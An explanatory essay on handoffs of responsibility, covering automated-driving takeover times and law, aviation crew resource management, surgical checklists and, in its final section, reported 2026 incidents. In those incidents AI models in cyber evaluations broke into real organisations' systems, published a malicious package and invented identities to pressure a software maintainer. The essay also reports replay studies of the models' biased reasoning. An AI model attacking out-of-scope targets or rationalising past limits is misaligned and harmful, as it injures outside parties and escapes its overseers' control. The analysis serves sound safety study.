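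Most drivers respond well within ten seconds. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies and found an average takeover time of about 2.7 seconds. People took longer when they were holding a device or looking at something other than the road, and were faster when the situation was urgent.

An average takeover time is a poor basis for a safety limit because slower drivers need more time. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, tested 26 drivers in a motorway simulator and told them to take over when they were ready. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds without another task, and some took nearly 29 seconds when they had something to read. These times show how long some drivers want when they are free to choose. The drivers were not in danger, and might have been faster if they had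 been.

Drivers can take over quickly and still drive poorly. In *"Take over!"*, Gold and colleagues (2013) gave drivers either five or seven seconds to avoid an obstacle. Those with less time decided sooner but drove worse. In *Transition to manual*, Merat and colleagues (2014) found that drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering after the automation switched off. By that measure, a driver could meet every requirement of a ten-second handover and still be steering unsteadily half a minute later.

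Information is the weakest part of the handoff from car to driver. A steering-wheel symbol and a chime alert the driver that she must act, but don't indicate why. An incoming air traffic controller watches the traffic before taking over, whereas a driver has to take control before she understands the situation. She may look straight at a stopped car without noticing it, and an eye-tracking camera will still classify her as attentive. A message such as "lane closed, stopped traffic ahead" would help, but the car can only give one if it has identified the problem, and often it hands over control because it hasn't.

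Ten seconds is usually enough time for a driver to put her hands on the wheel, but not always enough for her to understand what is happening on the road. An automated car can therefore hand back control safely only if it can keep driving without her until she does.

### If nobody confirms

When no one confirms a handoff, the machine must keep control. If a car's automated system switched itself off after ten seconds and the driver had fainted, no one would be controlling the car. The machine should instead repeat the request more strongly, move to the safest state it can reach, and warn others who might be affected. Regulation 157 follows this sequence, so the car stops with its hazard lights flashing.

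A car that stops in a live motorway lane may be hit from behind, and its passengers may get out into traffic. Moving to the hard shoulder would usually be safer, but the system would have to change lanes when its sensors or another part may already be failing. Designers therefore have to test the fallback as thoroughly as ordinary driving.

Some machines cannot safely stop while they wait for a human. An aircraft on approach must keep flying until a pilot responds, and a ventilator must keep running while a nurse reads the alarm. These machines have to continue in a reduced mode, such as holding a safe speed and altitude, until someone accepts the task. If a machine cannot do that, its designers should not let it take over when the human might be unavailable.

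### Who is responsible during the transition?

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates the legal role of "user-in-charge", a person who sits where a driver would and could take control but is not driving while an authorised system is engaged. This person is immune from prosecution for offences that arise from how the car drives, such as speeding or dangerous driving. Instead, a company called the authorised self-driving entity answers to the regulator for the car's behaviour. The user-in-charge keeps other duties, such as having insurance and staying fit to drive.

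After a transition demand, the immunity lasts until the person takes control or the transition period ends, whichever comes first. The Act requires an authorised car to give the person enough time to prepare and take over, to drive safely in the meantime, and to cope safely if nobody responds. The driver is therefore protected for the few seconds in which she is still working out what is going on, but she is liable for careless driving once she has taken control, although a court might consider how little time she had to prepare.

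Under the Act, a user-in-charge who never responds becomes legally responsible when the period ends, even though the car is still driving itself. Every other protocol in this section keeps the duty with the giver until the receiver accepts it.

Ending drivers' immunity even if they ignore a request to take over is defensible, because otherwise some would deliberately ignore it. Drivers who lose consciousness without warning can already rely on ordinary criminal defences. But the threat of prosecution can influence only drivers who have noticed the request, so the car still needs a fallback manoeuvre. In civil claims, the UK's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 requires the insurer to compensate victims of a crash that an automated car causes while driving itself. The insurer may then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault.

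Under German law, a driver using an automated system may turn away from the road but must stay alert enough to resume control without delay, either when the system prompts her or when obvious circumstances show that it can no longer cope. The duty to respond to obvious circumstances provides a backup if the system fails to detect its own limits, but it also lets the driver and the system each rely on the other to notice trouble.

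No real case of this kind has yet tested the British rules. The Act became law in May 2024, but the government cannot authorise cars under it without detailed regulations, and in 2025 ministers were aiming for the second half of 2027. On that timetable, private motorists in 2026 still have no immunity, and a driver who uses lane-keeping and cruise control together remains responsible for the car throughout the journey. Ministers also planned pilots of self-driving taxis from spring 2026. A driverless taxi has nobody on board to receive a takeover request, so it must reach a safe stop by itself or with help from a remote operator.

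## Crew resource management

Two pilots can hand over the flight controls correctly and still leave nobody watching the altitude or the fuel. Crew resource management (CRM) is a set of training and procedures that get crew members to share information, monitor one another and speak up. Airlines adopted it after several accidents in which qualified crews missed a hazard shown on their own instruments.

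### A burned-out lamp and an empty tank

On the night of 29 December 1972, an Eastern Air Lines L-1011 was approaching Miami when the green light confirming that the nose wheel was down and locked failed to come on. NTSB's *Eastern Air Lines, Inc., L-1011, N310EA* (1973) describes how the crew climbed to 2,000 feet, turned west over the Everglades and engaged the autopilot. The first officer took out the light assembly and jammed it when he tried to put it back. The captain helped him, and twice told the second officer to climb into a bay below the cockpit and check the wheel's position. A maintenance specialist riding in the cockpit joined in.

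Meanwhile, the aircraft had begun to descend. The investigators thought that the captain might have leaned on his control wheel while turning to speak, which could switch off altitude hold while leaving the rest of the autopilot on. A chime sounded for half a second when the aircraft was 250 feet too low, but nobody mentioned it. A minute later, the approach controller saw an altitude of 900 feet on his radar display. The display sometimes showed wrong altitudes for a few sweeps, so he asked only, "how are things comin' along out there?" The crew replied at once that they would like to turn back, which reassured him. The aircraft hit the swamp 28 seconds later. Of the 176 people on board, 99 died in the crash and two later died of their injuries. The investigators found nothing that had been wrong with the aircraft before the crash except two burned-out bulbs.

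The captain had assigned several people to work on the lamp but had not assigned anyone to monitor the altitude. The NTSB found he had failed to ensure that a pilot was monitoring the flight at all times. It also remarked that everyone in the air traffic system has a responsibility to alert others to an apparent hazard, even when dealing with it is not their main duty. But people can easily leave a shared duty to someone else, and the controller had five other flights to handle. The evidence does not show whether each pilot assumed that another was watching the altitude or they all trusted the autopilot.

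Six years later, a United Airlines DC-8 ran out of fuel near Portland, Oregon. According to the NTSB's *United Airlines, Inc., McDonnell-Douglas DC-8-61, Portland, Oregon* (1979), the landing gear had dropped with a thump, and the cockpit lights did not confirm it was locked. The crew circled for about an hour while they investigated the problem and the flight attendants prepared the passengers for an emergency landing.

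The other two crew members raised the subject of fuel several times. At about 17:49 the first officer asked how much was left and was told 5,000 pounds. When the captain proposed another 15 minutes, the flight engineer said that this would "really run us low on fuel". The captain still planned to land at about 18:05 with 4,000 pounds. The aircraft was burning about 220 pounds a minute, so it would have had about 1,500 pounds left by then. When about 3,000 pounds remained, the aircraft was five miles from the airport and flying away from it, and nobody suggested turning towards the runway. The crew did not request an approach until the first engine had failed. The aircraft crashed about six miles short, killing ten people.

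United's manual told all crew members to advise the captain immediately of any departure from safe practices. But according to the NTSB, apparently nobody was specifically assigned to monitor the fuel. The investigators concluded that the other two flight crew members had either not grasped how serious the shortage was or had failed to convey their concern to the captain. The first officer did not state a direct view until an engine had stopped. The investigators also noted that a captain may take a first officer's silence as agreement. When that happens, having a second person there makes an error more likely to continue.

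The NTSB recommended training captains in "participative management" and other crew members in assertiveness (reproduced in FAA's *Accident Board Recommendations*). United began the first comprehensive American CRM programme in 1981. Flying's *A Watershed Event* describes the Portland accident as pivotal in the spread of CRM.

### Giving each check an owner

Airlines now designate one pilot as the pilot flying and the other as the pilot monitoring, who watches the flight path, the aircraft's systems and the pilot flying. The FAA's older term for the second role, "pilot not flying", didn't describe that pilot's duties. On the Eastern flight, a designated monitor could have been told to leave the lamp alone. The monitoring role is still broad, so a good briefing assigns specific tasks, especially when something breaks. A captain might say, "You fly and watch the altitude. I'll work on the gear.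 Tell me when we reach 6,000 pounds of fuel."

Standard callouts are words that a pilot must say at a set point, such as a certain height on approach, or when a value goes outside its limits. Because the call is due at a known moment, the other pilot can notice if it is missing and catch a colleague's lapse in attention, but only if they are listening for it. Many airlines also teach that a pilot who fails to answer two calls may be incapacitated, and that the other pilot should take over.

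In a challenge-and-response checklist, one pilot reads out an item, such as "flaps", and the other looks at the control and states its setting. The crew usually sets the controls from memory first, then uses the checklist to check the settings. The pilot who reads should also look at the control, so each item gets up to three checks if the pilots look before they speak.

Graded assertion is a procedure that a crew member follows when a colleague ignores a concern. In one version, which the pilot and psychologist Robert Besco published in the 1990s, the crew member probes, alerts, challenges and finally acts. The wording below is invented, but the fuel figures are from Portland.

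| Step | What the first officer might have said |
|---|---|
| Probe | "How much fuel do we have?" |
| Alert | "We have 3,000 pounds, which will last less than 14 minutes." |
| Challenge | "We have to turn for the runway now or we won't reach it." |
| Emergency action | "I'm turning in and declaring an emergency." |

The first officer had asked the question in the first row several times. The captain knew the number but evidently did not connect it with the time remaining, so asking again gave him no new information. An agreed sequence makes each step less of a personal affront, because both pilots know that an unanswered concern calls for the next step. The sequence is needed because rank affects how people speak. When Ute Fischer and Judith Orasanu asked pilots how they would get a colleague to correct an error, captains tended to choose commands and first officers hints. Graded assertion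 cannot help a crew member who has not noticed the danger, which may have been part of the problem at Portland.

### Answering without looking

Degani and Wiener (1990), in *Human Factors of Flight-Deck Checklists*, studied how crews use checklists in daily operations. An observer rode in the cockpit with 42 crews from one U.S. airline on 72 flights totaling about 140 hours. The crews did not know exactly what the researchers were studying. The researchers also interviewed 15 pilots from seven airlines.

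Pilots often answered a challenge as soon as they heard it, without looking at the control, especially in busy periods such as the approach. Some pilots reading the checklist kept their eyes on the card and did not check their colleague's answer. At night, some took out the card but left the light off and recited the items from memory. Others touched the card without removing it from its slot. Several read out a group of items together and got a string of answers back. On a recording, most of these exchanges would have sounded correct.

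Some pilots seemed to know that their answers were unreliable. They finished the spoken checklist and then looked over the controls to see whether what they had said was true. This recovers some of the checklist's protection, but only if the pilot has time and nobody interrupts.

Looking at a control doesn't always reveal a wrong setting either. Many of the pilots Degani and Wiener interviewed said they had at some time looked at a control in the wrong position and seen it in the right one. After hundreds of flights with the flap lever at 5 degrees, a pilot may see it there when it is at zero. A second pilot with the same experience is liable to make the same mistake.

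The checklist can also rest on an assumption about what others have done. In one incident, mechanics in Chicago left the start levers of a three-engined aircraft in the idle position after working on an engine. The crew used a shortened checklist for intermediate stops, which omitted the levers because the crew had checked them earlier in the day. All three crew members missed the change and began starting an engine with the levers in the wrong position. The shortened checklist was safe only if nobody had touched the controls since the last flight.

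Interruptions caused other omissions. Before a Northwest Airlines MD-80 crashed on takeoff from Detroit in 1987, the crew was dealing with new weather information and runway data when it would normally have run the taxi checklist. By the time the crew finished, the aircraft had passed the places that usually reminded pilots to start the checklist, and it took off without its flaps extended. A paper card has no marker for the last item completed, so a crew that stops halfway has to remember where it was. One American airline tells crews to start again from the top, which Degani and Wiener considered reasonable only for short lists.

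They also cite Swain and Guttmann's estimates for nuclear plants, which put the chance of omitting an item at one in 100 when people have no way to tick it off and three in 1,000 when they do. If omissions are independent, the chance of missing at least one item on a list of 20 is 18% without ticks and 6% with them. Ticks help people keep their place, but people can tick an item without looking at it as easily as they can say "set" without looking.

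Degani and Wiener observed only one airline and gave no rates for these habits, so their study cannot show how common the habits were. It does explain why a company that audits checklist completion may learn little about whether crews actually check each item.

### Measuring whether CRM works

Researchers usually evaluate training at four levels: whether trainees liked it, what they learned, whether they behaved differently, and whether the organisation got better results. In 2001, Eduardo Salas and colleagues reviewed 58 accounts of CRM training and found generally favourable reactions, more learning and better behaviour, but could not tell whether the training had improved safety. Their 2006 update covered 28 more studies, many from outside aviation. Trainees still liked the training, but the results for learning and behaviour were mixed, and the effect on safety was still unknown. In 2008,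 Paul O'Connor and colleagues combined 16 studies in a meta-analysis and found large effects on attitudes and behaviour and a medium effect on knowledge.

The evidence on behaviour matters most here, because pilots can like a course and still not check the altimeter. However, much of that evidence comes from simulators, where crews know that an instructor is watching. The pilots who answered without looking on Degani and Wiener's flights might well have looked during an assessment.

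Accident rates would be more convincing evidence, but airline accidents are too rare to show reliably whether CRM works. Suppose, with invented figures, that an airline makes 500,000 flights a year and has one accident due to poor teamwork per million flights. It should expect five such accidents in ten years, or 2.5 in the next ten if CRM halves the risk. There would still be a 23% probability that, by chance, the second decade would have at least as many of these accidents as the first.

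Combining data from many airlines would reduce the role of chance but would not isolate the effect of CRM. After the Eastern accident, the NTSB also urged the FAA to speed up its rules on ground proximity warnings and to consider having controllers help crews whose altitude looked wrong. Either measure could have prevented the same kind of accident. Regulators later made CRM training compulsory for airlines, so there was no large group of similar crews without it for comparison.

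Surgery offers a better test because deaths are much more common. In 2010, Julia Neily and colleagues reported on 108 hospitals run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs, 74 of which had introduced team training based on CRM, with briefings and checklists in the operating theatre. Annual surgical mortality fell by 18% in the trained hospitals and by 7% in the others. The hospitals were not randomly assigned to the training, so other differences between them may have contributed, but the study is some of the best evidence that CRM can affect survival.

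### The surgical checklist

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items and requires the team to pause before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the theatre. At the second pause, team members introduce themselves by name and role, confirm the patient and the operation, and discuss what might go wrong. The briefing is supposed to make it easier for a nurse to speak up later.

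In 2009, Alex Haynes and colleagues published a study of a surgical safety checklist at eight hospitals in eight countries. They compared 3,733 patients treated before the hospitals introduced the checklist with 3,955 treated afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the rate of major complications fell from 11% to 7%. The share of patients who received all six of the tracked safety steps rose from 34% to 57%.

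Ontario then required its hospitals to use a surgical checklist. In 2014, David Urbach and colleagues compared the three months before and after its introduction at 101 hospitals, with more than 100,000 procedures in each period. The adjusted death rate was 0.71% before and 0.65% after, and complications went from 3.86% to 3.82%. Neither difference was statistically significant. The confidence interval for deaths ran from a 20% reduction in the odds to a 3% increase. The checklist may therefore have helped a little, but an effect as large as the near-halving of deaths in the earlier study was very unlikely in Ontario.

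Lucian Leape, a pioneer of research on medical safety, argued that the Ontario teams had probably not used the checklist properly. Hospitals reported their own compliance, which was very high, and nobody required them to train their teams. Three months may also have been too short to change habits. If he was right, the Ontario teams did on a large scale what the nurses did when they signed for a double check without making one.

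Direct observation elsewhere shows this is plausible. In 2013, Sharon Pickering and colleagues reported watching 294 operations in British hospitals. Teams attempted the pause before the incision in 87% of them, but they communicated all the required information in only 55% of those pauses, and part of the team was missing in nearly a quarter of them. Teams attempted the final pause in just 9% of operations.

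But poor use may not explain the whole difference. The eight-hospital study had no comparison group, and its hospitals had chosen to take part and knew researchers were watching. They also had more room for improvement than Ontario's hospitals, where the death rate started at 0.71%. Deaths fell most clearly at the four sites in poorer countries, from 2.1% to 1.0%, while the fall from 0.9% to 0.6% at the richer sites could have been due to chance. A trial that compared hospitals given only the form with hospitals given the form and team training would separate these explanations better than either study can.

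### Can automation be a crew member?

The Eastern crew relied on the autopilot to watch the altitude, as they might have relied on a third pilot. In 2004, Gary Klein and colleagues described what automation would need to be a "team player". Among other things, its human partners must be able to predict and redirect it, and it must make its state and intentions obvious. All parties must also enter a "basic compact", agreeing to warn the others if they can no longer do their part. An autopilot that stops holding altitude and signals this only by turning off a small light barely meets that last condition.

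Human-autonomy teaming research is about software that has its own role in a task and depends on its teammates as they depend on it. In 2018, Nathan McNeese and colleagues studied three-member teams that flew a simulated drone to photograph targets. Each team's pilot was a computer program, an inexperienced person, or an expert playing the part of the program. Teams with the expert did best. Teams with the program scored about the same overall as those with an inexperienced pilot but handled each target less efficiently. The program was weak at communication because it did not anticipate what its teammates would need to know. A colleague who knows the plan often volunteers such information, as the flight engineer did at Portland.

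Aircraft manufacturers have proposed extended minimum-crew operations, in which one pilot would fly alone during the cruise while the other slept, typically for two to two and a half hours. The European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA, commissioned a study of whether this could be as safe as having two pilots at the controls. The study concluded that, with current cockpit designs and within the limits of the research, equivalent safety "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated".

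Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, examined each task of a flight and drew on two simulator experiments. Their most frequent concern was that nobody would cross-check the lone pilot's decisions. In one experiment, a pilot dealing with a medical emergency chose the wrong airport for a diversion, and the crew corrected this only after the resting pilot returned. When an emergency cut a rest period short, crews struggled to work as a team again, partly because the second pilot had just woken up and had missed so much. Pilots flying alone also reported being bored.

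Other results were more favourable. Crews handled an engine fire equally well whether or not one pilot had been resting, and workload during the solo period was comfortable. The experiment found no evidence that grogginess after sleep harmed performance, although earlier research suggests that grogginess can last up to 35 minutes. The samples were too small to rule out a difference. However, most pilots in one experiment had trouble following the rule that a woken colleague must wait before helping, especially if that colleague was the captain.

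Under current guidance, one pilot may already take a controlled rest of up to 45 minutes during cruise, followed by 20 minutes to wake up fully, while the other flies. Rutten and colleagues therefore compared the proposal for a lone pilot in the cruise with this practice, which leaves the flying pilot without a cross-check for about an hour. They could not judge whether new equipment would make up for the longer time alone, because manufacturers had not given them the details. AINonline's *EASA Pauses Its Single-Pilot Operations Research* (2025) reported that EASA wanted more research and new technology before it could recommend going ahead.

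The international pilots' federation, IFALPA, goes further and argues that automation cannot replace the second pilot without compromising safety. Its members have an obvious interest in that conclusion, and the study does not establish it. The study failed to demonstrate equal safety with today's cockpits, which leaves open whether a different cockpit could achieve it. Mosier and Skitka also found that two-pilot crews were no better protected against automation bias than pilots flying alone, so a second pilot does not catch every error.

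Still, a second pilot does several jobs that current airliners do only in part.

| Job of the second pilot | What the aircraft can do | What it does not yet do |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-check decisions | Flag settings that designers know to be wrong | Question a permitted but poor choice, such as an unsuitable airport |
| Press an ignored concern | Give stronger warnings about terrain, other aircraft or a stall | Press a concern that no designer foresaw |
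| Volunteer information | Display predictions and messages | Judge what this pilot has overlooked |
| Brief a returning colleague | Show the aircraft's status and a log of events | Explain the reasons for earlier decisions and agree who will do what |
| Notice that the pilot is unwell | Sound an alert after a long period without input | Reliably detect incapacitation and take over all the pilot's duties |

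Automation works best where designers can specify the hazard and the response in advance. A ground proximity warning works like graded assertion, escalating from a caution to an order to pull up, regardless of the pilot's rank. Some aircraft can also fly a collision-avoidance manoeuvre automatically. At Portland, a modern flight computer could have predicted the fuel remaining at landing, but someone would still have had to persuade a captain preoccupied with the landing gear to act on that prediction.

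## The 2026 cyber-evaluation incidents

Unlike a ground proximity warning, which has one fixed job, an AI agent may pursue a goal for a day or more by whatever route it finds. In 2026 the American company Anthropic discovered that several of its Claude models had broken into real organisations' computer systems during tests that it thought had no internet connection. Responsibility for keeping the tests contained passed from Anthropic to a testing company, Irregular, and in practice to the models themselves, but no one at any point confirmed that the connection was closed.

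The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must retrieve hidden information, the flag, from a fictional company's network. Developers run them before release to learn how much damage a model could do, so they switch off the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three incidents in July. In September Anthropic added a fourth, from January, and published a much longer assessment. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'* names Irregular as the builder of all four tests.

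| Model | What it did outside the exercise | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Entered another organisation's system and read one person's personal information | It used up its computing allowance |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Entered the system of a real company that shared the fictional target's name. In one run it deleted a user's account | The company's system stopped responding |
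| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | Entered one company's system | It recognised a real company and stopped |

### What each party assumed

Anthropic's prompts told the models that they had no internet access. Anthropic had not confirmed this, and blames "a misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner" for the open connection. Neither company has said publicly who was supposed to make sure it was closed.

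| Party | What it assumed | What it could have checked | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The test machines could not reach the internet | Every route out of the test network, and the activity logs | Before the runs, and while they were under way |
| Irregular | The target's name belonged to no real company, and the network was set up as intended | The name and the internet settings | When it built the test, and again before each use |
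| Claude models | Whatever they could reach was part of the exercise | Whether a system was real, and whether they had permission to enter it | On first reaching a system they had not been told about |

Trying to open a web page from the model's starting machine might not have been enough. In the Opus 4.7 test, that machine had direct internet access, but the internal research model reached the internet through the machines it was supposed to attack. Somebody would have had to test every machine in the exercise.

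Irregular did check the name. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that the company normally searches for real businesses before it picks a fictional name, but this domain was obscure and its engineers missed it. Even a thorough search can go out of date, because anyone can register a new domain the next day. Irregular now plans to repeat the search before each run.

The runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, long enough for a person to step in. But Anthropic monitored only some high-risk evaluations live, and for the rest it generally ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. A sample could easily miss the incidents, which Irregular puts at fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually hundreds of steps into a run. At one in 10,000, a reviewer who read 1,000 randomly chosen transcripts would have about a 10% chance of seeing even one. An attack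 on the wrong target is also hard to pick out because the logs of a hacking exercise contain so many intended attacks.

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July that its agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face prompted Anthropic to search its own records. OpenAI's agents had broken out of an isolated environment, whereas Claude had used a connection that was already open. Anthropic began the search on 23 July, stopped its cyber evaluations the same day and had found three incidents by the next. Nobody had made this check since at least January, but it took only two days once people were assigned to it. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach by the end of July had not noticed anything.

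The first search covered about 141,000 runs but missed a set of transcripts that included the January incident. Anthropic found those transcripts in August while gathering records for an outside investigator. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

### What the models were told about their targets

According to Irregular, the model's instructions gave the target's name and its addresses inside the test network. Some models targeted the real domain "despite receiving no such instructions". According to Anthropic, none of the prompts specified which systems were in scope or limited where Claude could look for the flag.

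Both statements can be true. A technician told that the faulty line is at pole 12 knows where to go, but has not been told to stay off pole 13. The companies may also be describing different prompts. Irregular focuses on the test with the duplicated name, which it ran for several customers, and it varies the settings between experiments. Publishing the exact prompt for that test would settle the matter. Anthropic has released the Mythos 5 transcript, but it is from a different exercise.

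The two companies also seem to disagree about how far the problem extended. Irregular traces it to "a single evaluation scenario", but Anthropic reports that its first three incidents each involved a different scenario and that the fourth involved another challenge in the same environment. Irregular may be referring only to the duplicated name. If it also means the open internet connection, the accounts conflict. The difference matters because a fault shared by several tests is more likely to come from how the companies work together than from one engineer's mistake.

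### Replaying the Mythos 5 run

In its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes between actions, Mythos 5 repeatedly described the internet as a simulation. Anthropic used resampling to test how much this description explained the model's behavior. Researchers returned to a chosen point in the transcript, changed some of the text, and recorded what the model did next. Repeating this many times shows how often the change affects the model's behavior.

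They also showed each output from the run, on its own, to separate copies of Mythos 5 and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be real. During the run, Mythos 5 clearly said the output was real in three cases, about 1% of its actions. It treated the output as part of the simulation in 72% and did not address whether it was real in 27%.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to Mythos 5 in the run, which had to raise the question unprompted, while researchers asked the copies directly. The copies also lacked the earlier context, including Anthropic's assurance that there was no internet access. Such an assurance would change how a model interprets evidence to the contrary.

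But the assurance was there from the first line, so it cannot easily explain why the model's answers changed during the run. Anthropic interrupted the transcript at many points to ask whether the model's actions might affect real systems. Shortly after Mythos 5 had committed to publishing the package, it said they might in about 88% of answers. That figure fell to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero when the package was published, around action 1,400. It rose again to about 40% after the software condensed the record of earlier steps for the second time. The model's own accumulated reasoning seems to have influenced its answers as much as any new evidence did.

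In replays, researchers added signs that the system was real just before Mythos 5 committed to the plan. The share of replays in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead in about 45% of replays with or without the signs. It stopped publishing by the original route only when told outright that the system was on the public internet, and in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

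Researchers also tried reminding the model that only the systems named in the task were in scope and that it should not touch any others. Mythos 5 never stopped without a reminder. It stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing in its context, but in only 55% when one step of its own activity followed the reminder, 45% after two steps and 40% after three. Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect" and saw the same pattern in the Opus 4.7 and research-model runs.

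The Mythos 5 run had 1,881 actions, so an instruction that loses more than half its effect in three steps offers little protection over a day's work. But the researchers inserted the instruction into a run that had already gone out of bounds. The same instruction at the start might have kept the model in bounds.

### Giving the model a way to stop

The internal research model first pursued its task as intended. Irregular's test ran each target for only 24 hours, so the environment automatically shut the target down, and the model began to search for it elsewhere. The model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was inside a sealed copy. It reached the same conclusion in 75% of replays of this stretch. Copies of the model that saw each piece of evidence separately interpreted 66% of it as real, compared with 31% in the original run.

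The evidence at this stage was mixed because one well-known site was missing and some replies came back implausibly fast. The model's mistake was therefore more understandable than Mythos 5's. The model also admitted fault more readily, agreeing every time it was asked that it had been at least partly biased.

In another set of replays, researchers changed the instructions to let the model end the exercise without penalty if a fault had made it impossible and the model gave a valid reason. The model stopped within four turns in every replay that began when it lost its target. It stopped within ten turns in 40% of the replays that began later, when it was already debating whether the internet was real.

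This is among the most useful results in the assessment. It suggests that the model attacked outsiders partly because it had no acceptable way to report failure. Pilots need to be able to say "unable" for the same reason. The offer worked much better before the model had settled on an alternative.

A model also needs a working way to abort a task. The early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable, recognised this and gave the command to abort, but a fault in Anthropic's testing software kept the command from taking effect. The model tried to abort seven more times during the run, and between attempts it broke into another organisation's system. It hardly bears all the blame for continuing the task, but nothing required it to attack anyone in the meantime.

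### Real, but was it permitted?

When researchers asked Opus 4.7 at various points whether the company it attacked was real, it said yes 89% of the time. It also said 75% of the time that it had permission to enter the system. It inferred this permission because the site was reachable from the exercise and had the right name, much as the evening technician took an unlocked gate as permission to start work.

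The researchers then replayed the discovery of the site with different pieces of text added.

| Added text | Only read pages or data | Tried to change data, get past a login or scan the system | Any contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 21% | 69% |
| A record showing that the business was years old | 50% | 17% | 67% |
| A notice on the site that access was not permitted | 21% | 2% | 23% |
| A message from the operator prohibiting access | 0% | 0% | 0% |

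Proof that the company was real made almost no difference, which makes sense because the model already believed it was. The notice on the site greatly reduced contact, and the operator's message ended it. A designer who focused on making the real world look more real would have missed what governed this model's behaviour.

Opus 4.7's reasoning raised the subject of permission unprompted in only 1.5% of replays. When researchers asked who had granted the permission and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model acknowledged every time that it did not. Like "Which airline is on the tail?", this question could not be answered by rote, but it was also leading, so its wording may partly explain the model's answer.

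### How far to trust the replays

Replays show how a model responds to an edited record, which may differ from how it would have acted in the original incident. In the longer replays, another Claude model simulated the replies from outside systems. Most replays began with a history of harmful steps, and a model may continue that pattern. The researchers could not read every result, so they relied heavily on automated graders, which are also language models. They trust comparisons between conditions more than any single percentage, because a grader that is too strict or too lenient will usually err in the same direction in both conditions. By that standard, the effect of the operator's message on Opus 4.7 is reliable, while the 79% figure for Mythos 5 is only approximate.

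Anthropic also tried to read the models' internal activity. It found faint signs that Mythos 5 was less sure it was in a simulation than its words suggested. But the tools can produce made-up explanations, and Anthropic treats the result as inconclusive.

A developer investigating its own models has a commercial interest in what it finds. Anthropic's harshest findings are more credible because they go against that interest, particularly where they contradict what it said in July. Its more favorable conclusions, that the incidents reveal no new kind of misalignment (an AI system acting against its developers' intentions) and that newer models behave better, need outside confirmation. In simulated versions of the exercise, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. But in these tests the newer models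 did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was fake.

### Why Anthropic changed its diagnosis

In July Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software that connects a model to its tools and its task. Claude had been told there was no internet, so it treated what it found as part of the exercise, "arguably reasonably". Anthropic was also encouraged that its latest model had stopped by itself.

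That diagnosis took the models' written reasoning largely at face value. In September Anthropic acknowledged that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said it believed. It had been in a hurry to disclose. When researchers were later able to edit the evidence, Mythos 5's statements about the simulation changed easily, but its actions barely changed. If a false belief had been the main cause, correcting it should have had more effect on the model's actions.

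The encouraging case also looked weaker. When researchers replayed the internal model from the moment it recognised a real company, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. Anthropic points out that repeated small chances can add up. If the model had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in each block of ten actions, it would stop within 100 actions about 43% of the time. If the chances were not independent, it might have continued indefinitely.

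Anthropic now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and to recklessness, a willingness to risk harm to finish the task. It still believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four. An interim account, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), had come close to this view at the end of August, attributing the incidents to failures of both security and alignment.

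### An unowned check, misaligned models or both

The models got out because nobody was responsible for checking that the test environment was closed. Anthropic relied on it being closed, and admits that it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense". The first lesson Irregular lists is to communicate more clearly about how each test is set up. The published accounts contain no testimony from the people involved, so it is harder to say whether this was diffusion of responsibility or a sincere but false belief that someone had tested the network.

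Irregular argues that the real company's site was so poorly protected that most leading models could have broken in, and that the incident therefore reveals little about any particular model. This is reasonable as a point about ability, but it does not follow for behaviour, because a model that can break into a system may still not do so.

Researchers ran replays with nine models, starting from the point where Mythos 5 had committed to its plan. Mythos 5 held back on the next step in about 23% of replays. The other eight all held back more often, so the same open connection would have been less dangerous with a different model using it. Four of the eight held back in about 80% of replays or more, including two that held back every time.

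A separate British case makes it harder to blame everything on a false assurance. In July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a similar exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. Kumari recounts in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that the model tried unsuccessfully to get malicious code into a real software project and invented identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it.

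AISI found that Mythos 5 often persisted even after being told its target was a real person unrelated to the test. This is worse than Anthropic's September result, in which an unambiguous statement mostly made the model stop. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays from one point in that run, compared with 0–13% for three other models. AISI had allowed internet access deliberately, so a missed network check cannot explain this incident, although that decision did create the opportunity.

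Even if the model is called misaligned, human decisions are part of the explanation. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them on some tasks designed to teach it to accept failure and respect boundaries. Anthropic chose the other version because employees found it more usable and its safety scores were only slightly lower. The company now calls leaving out those tasks a mistake. In a later experiment, a version trained on a wider range of such tasks averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

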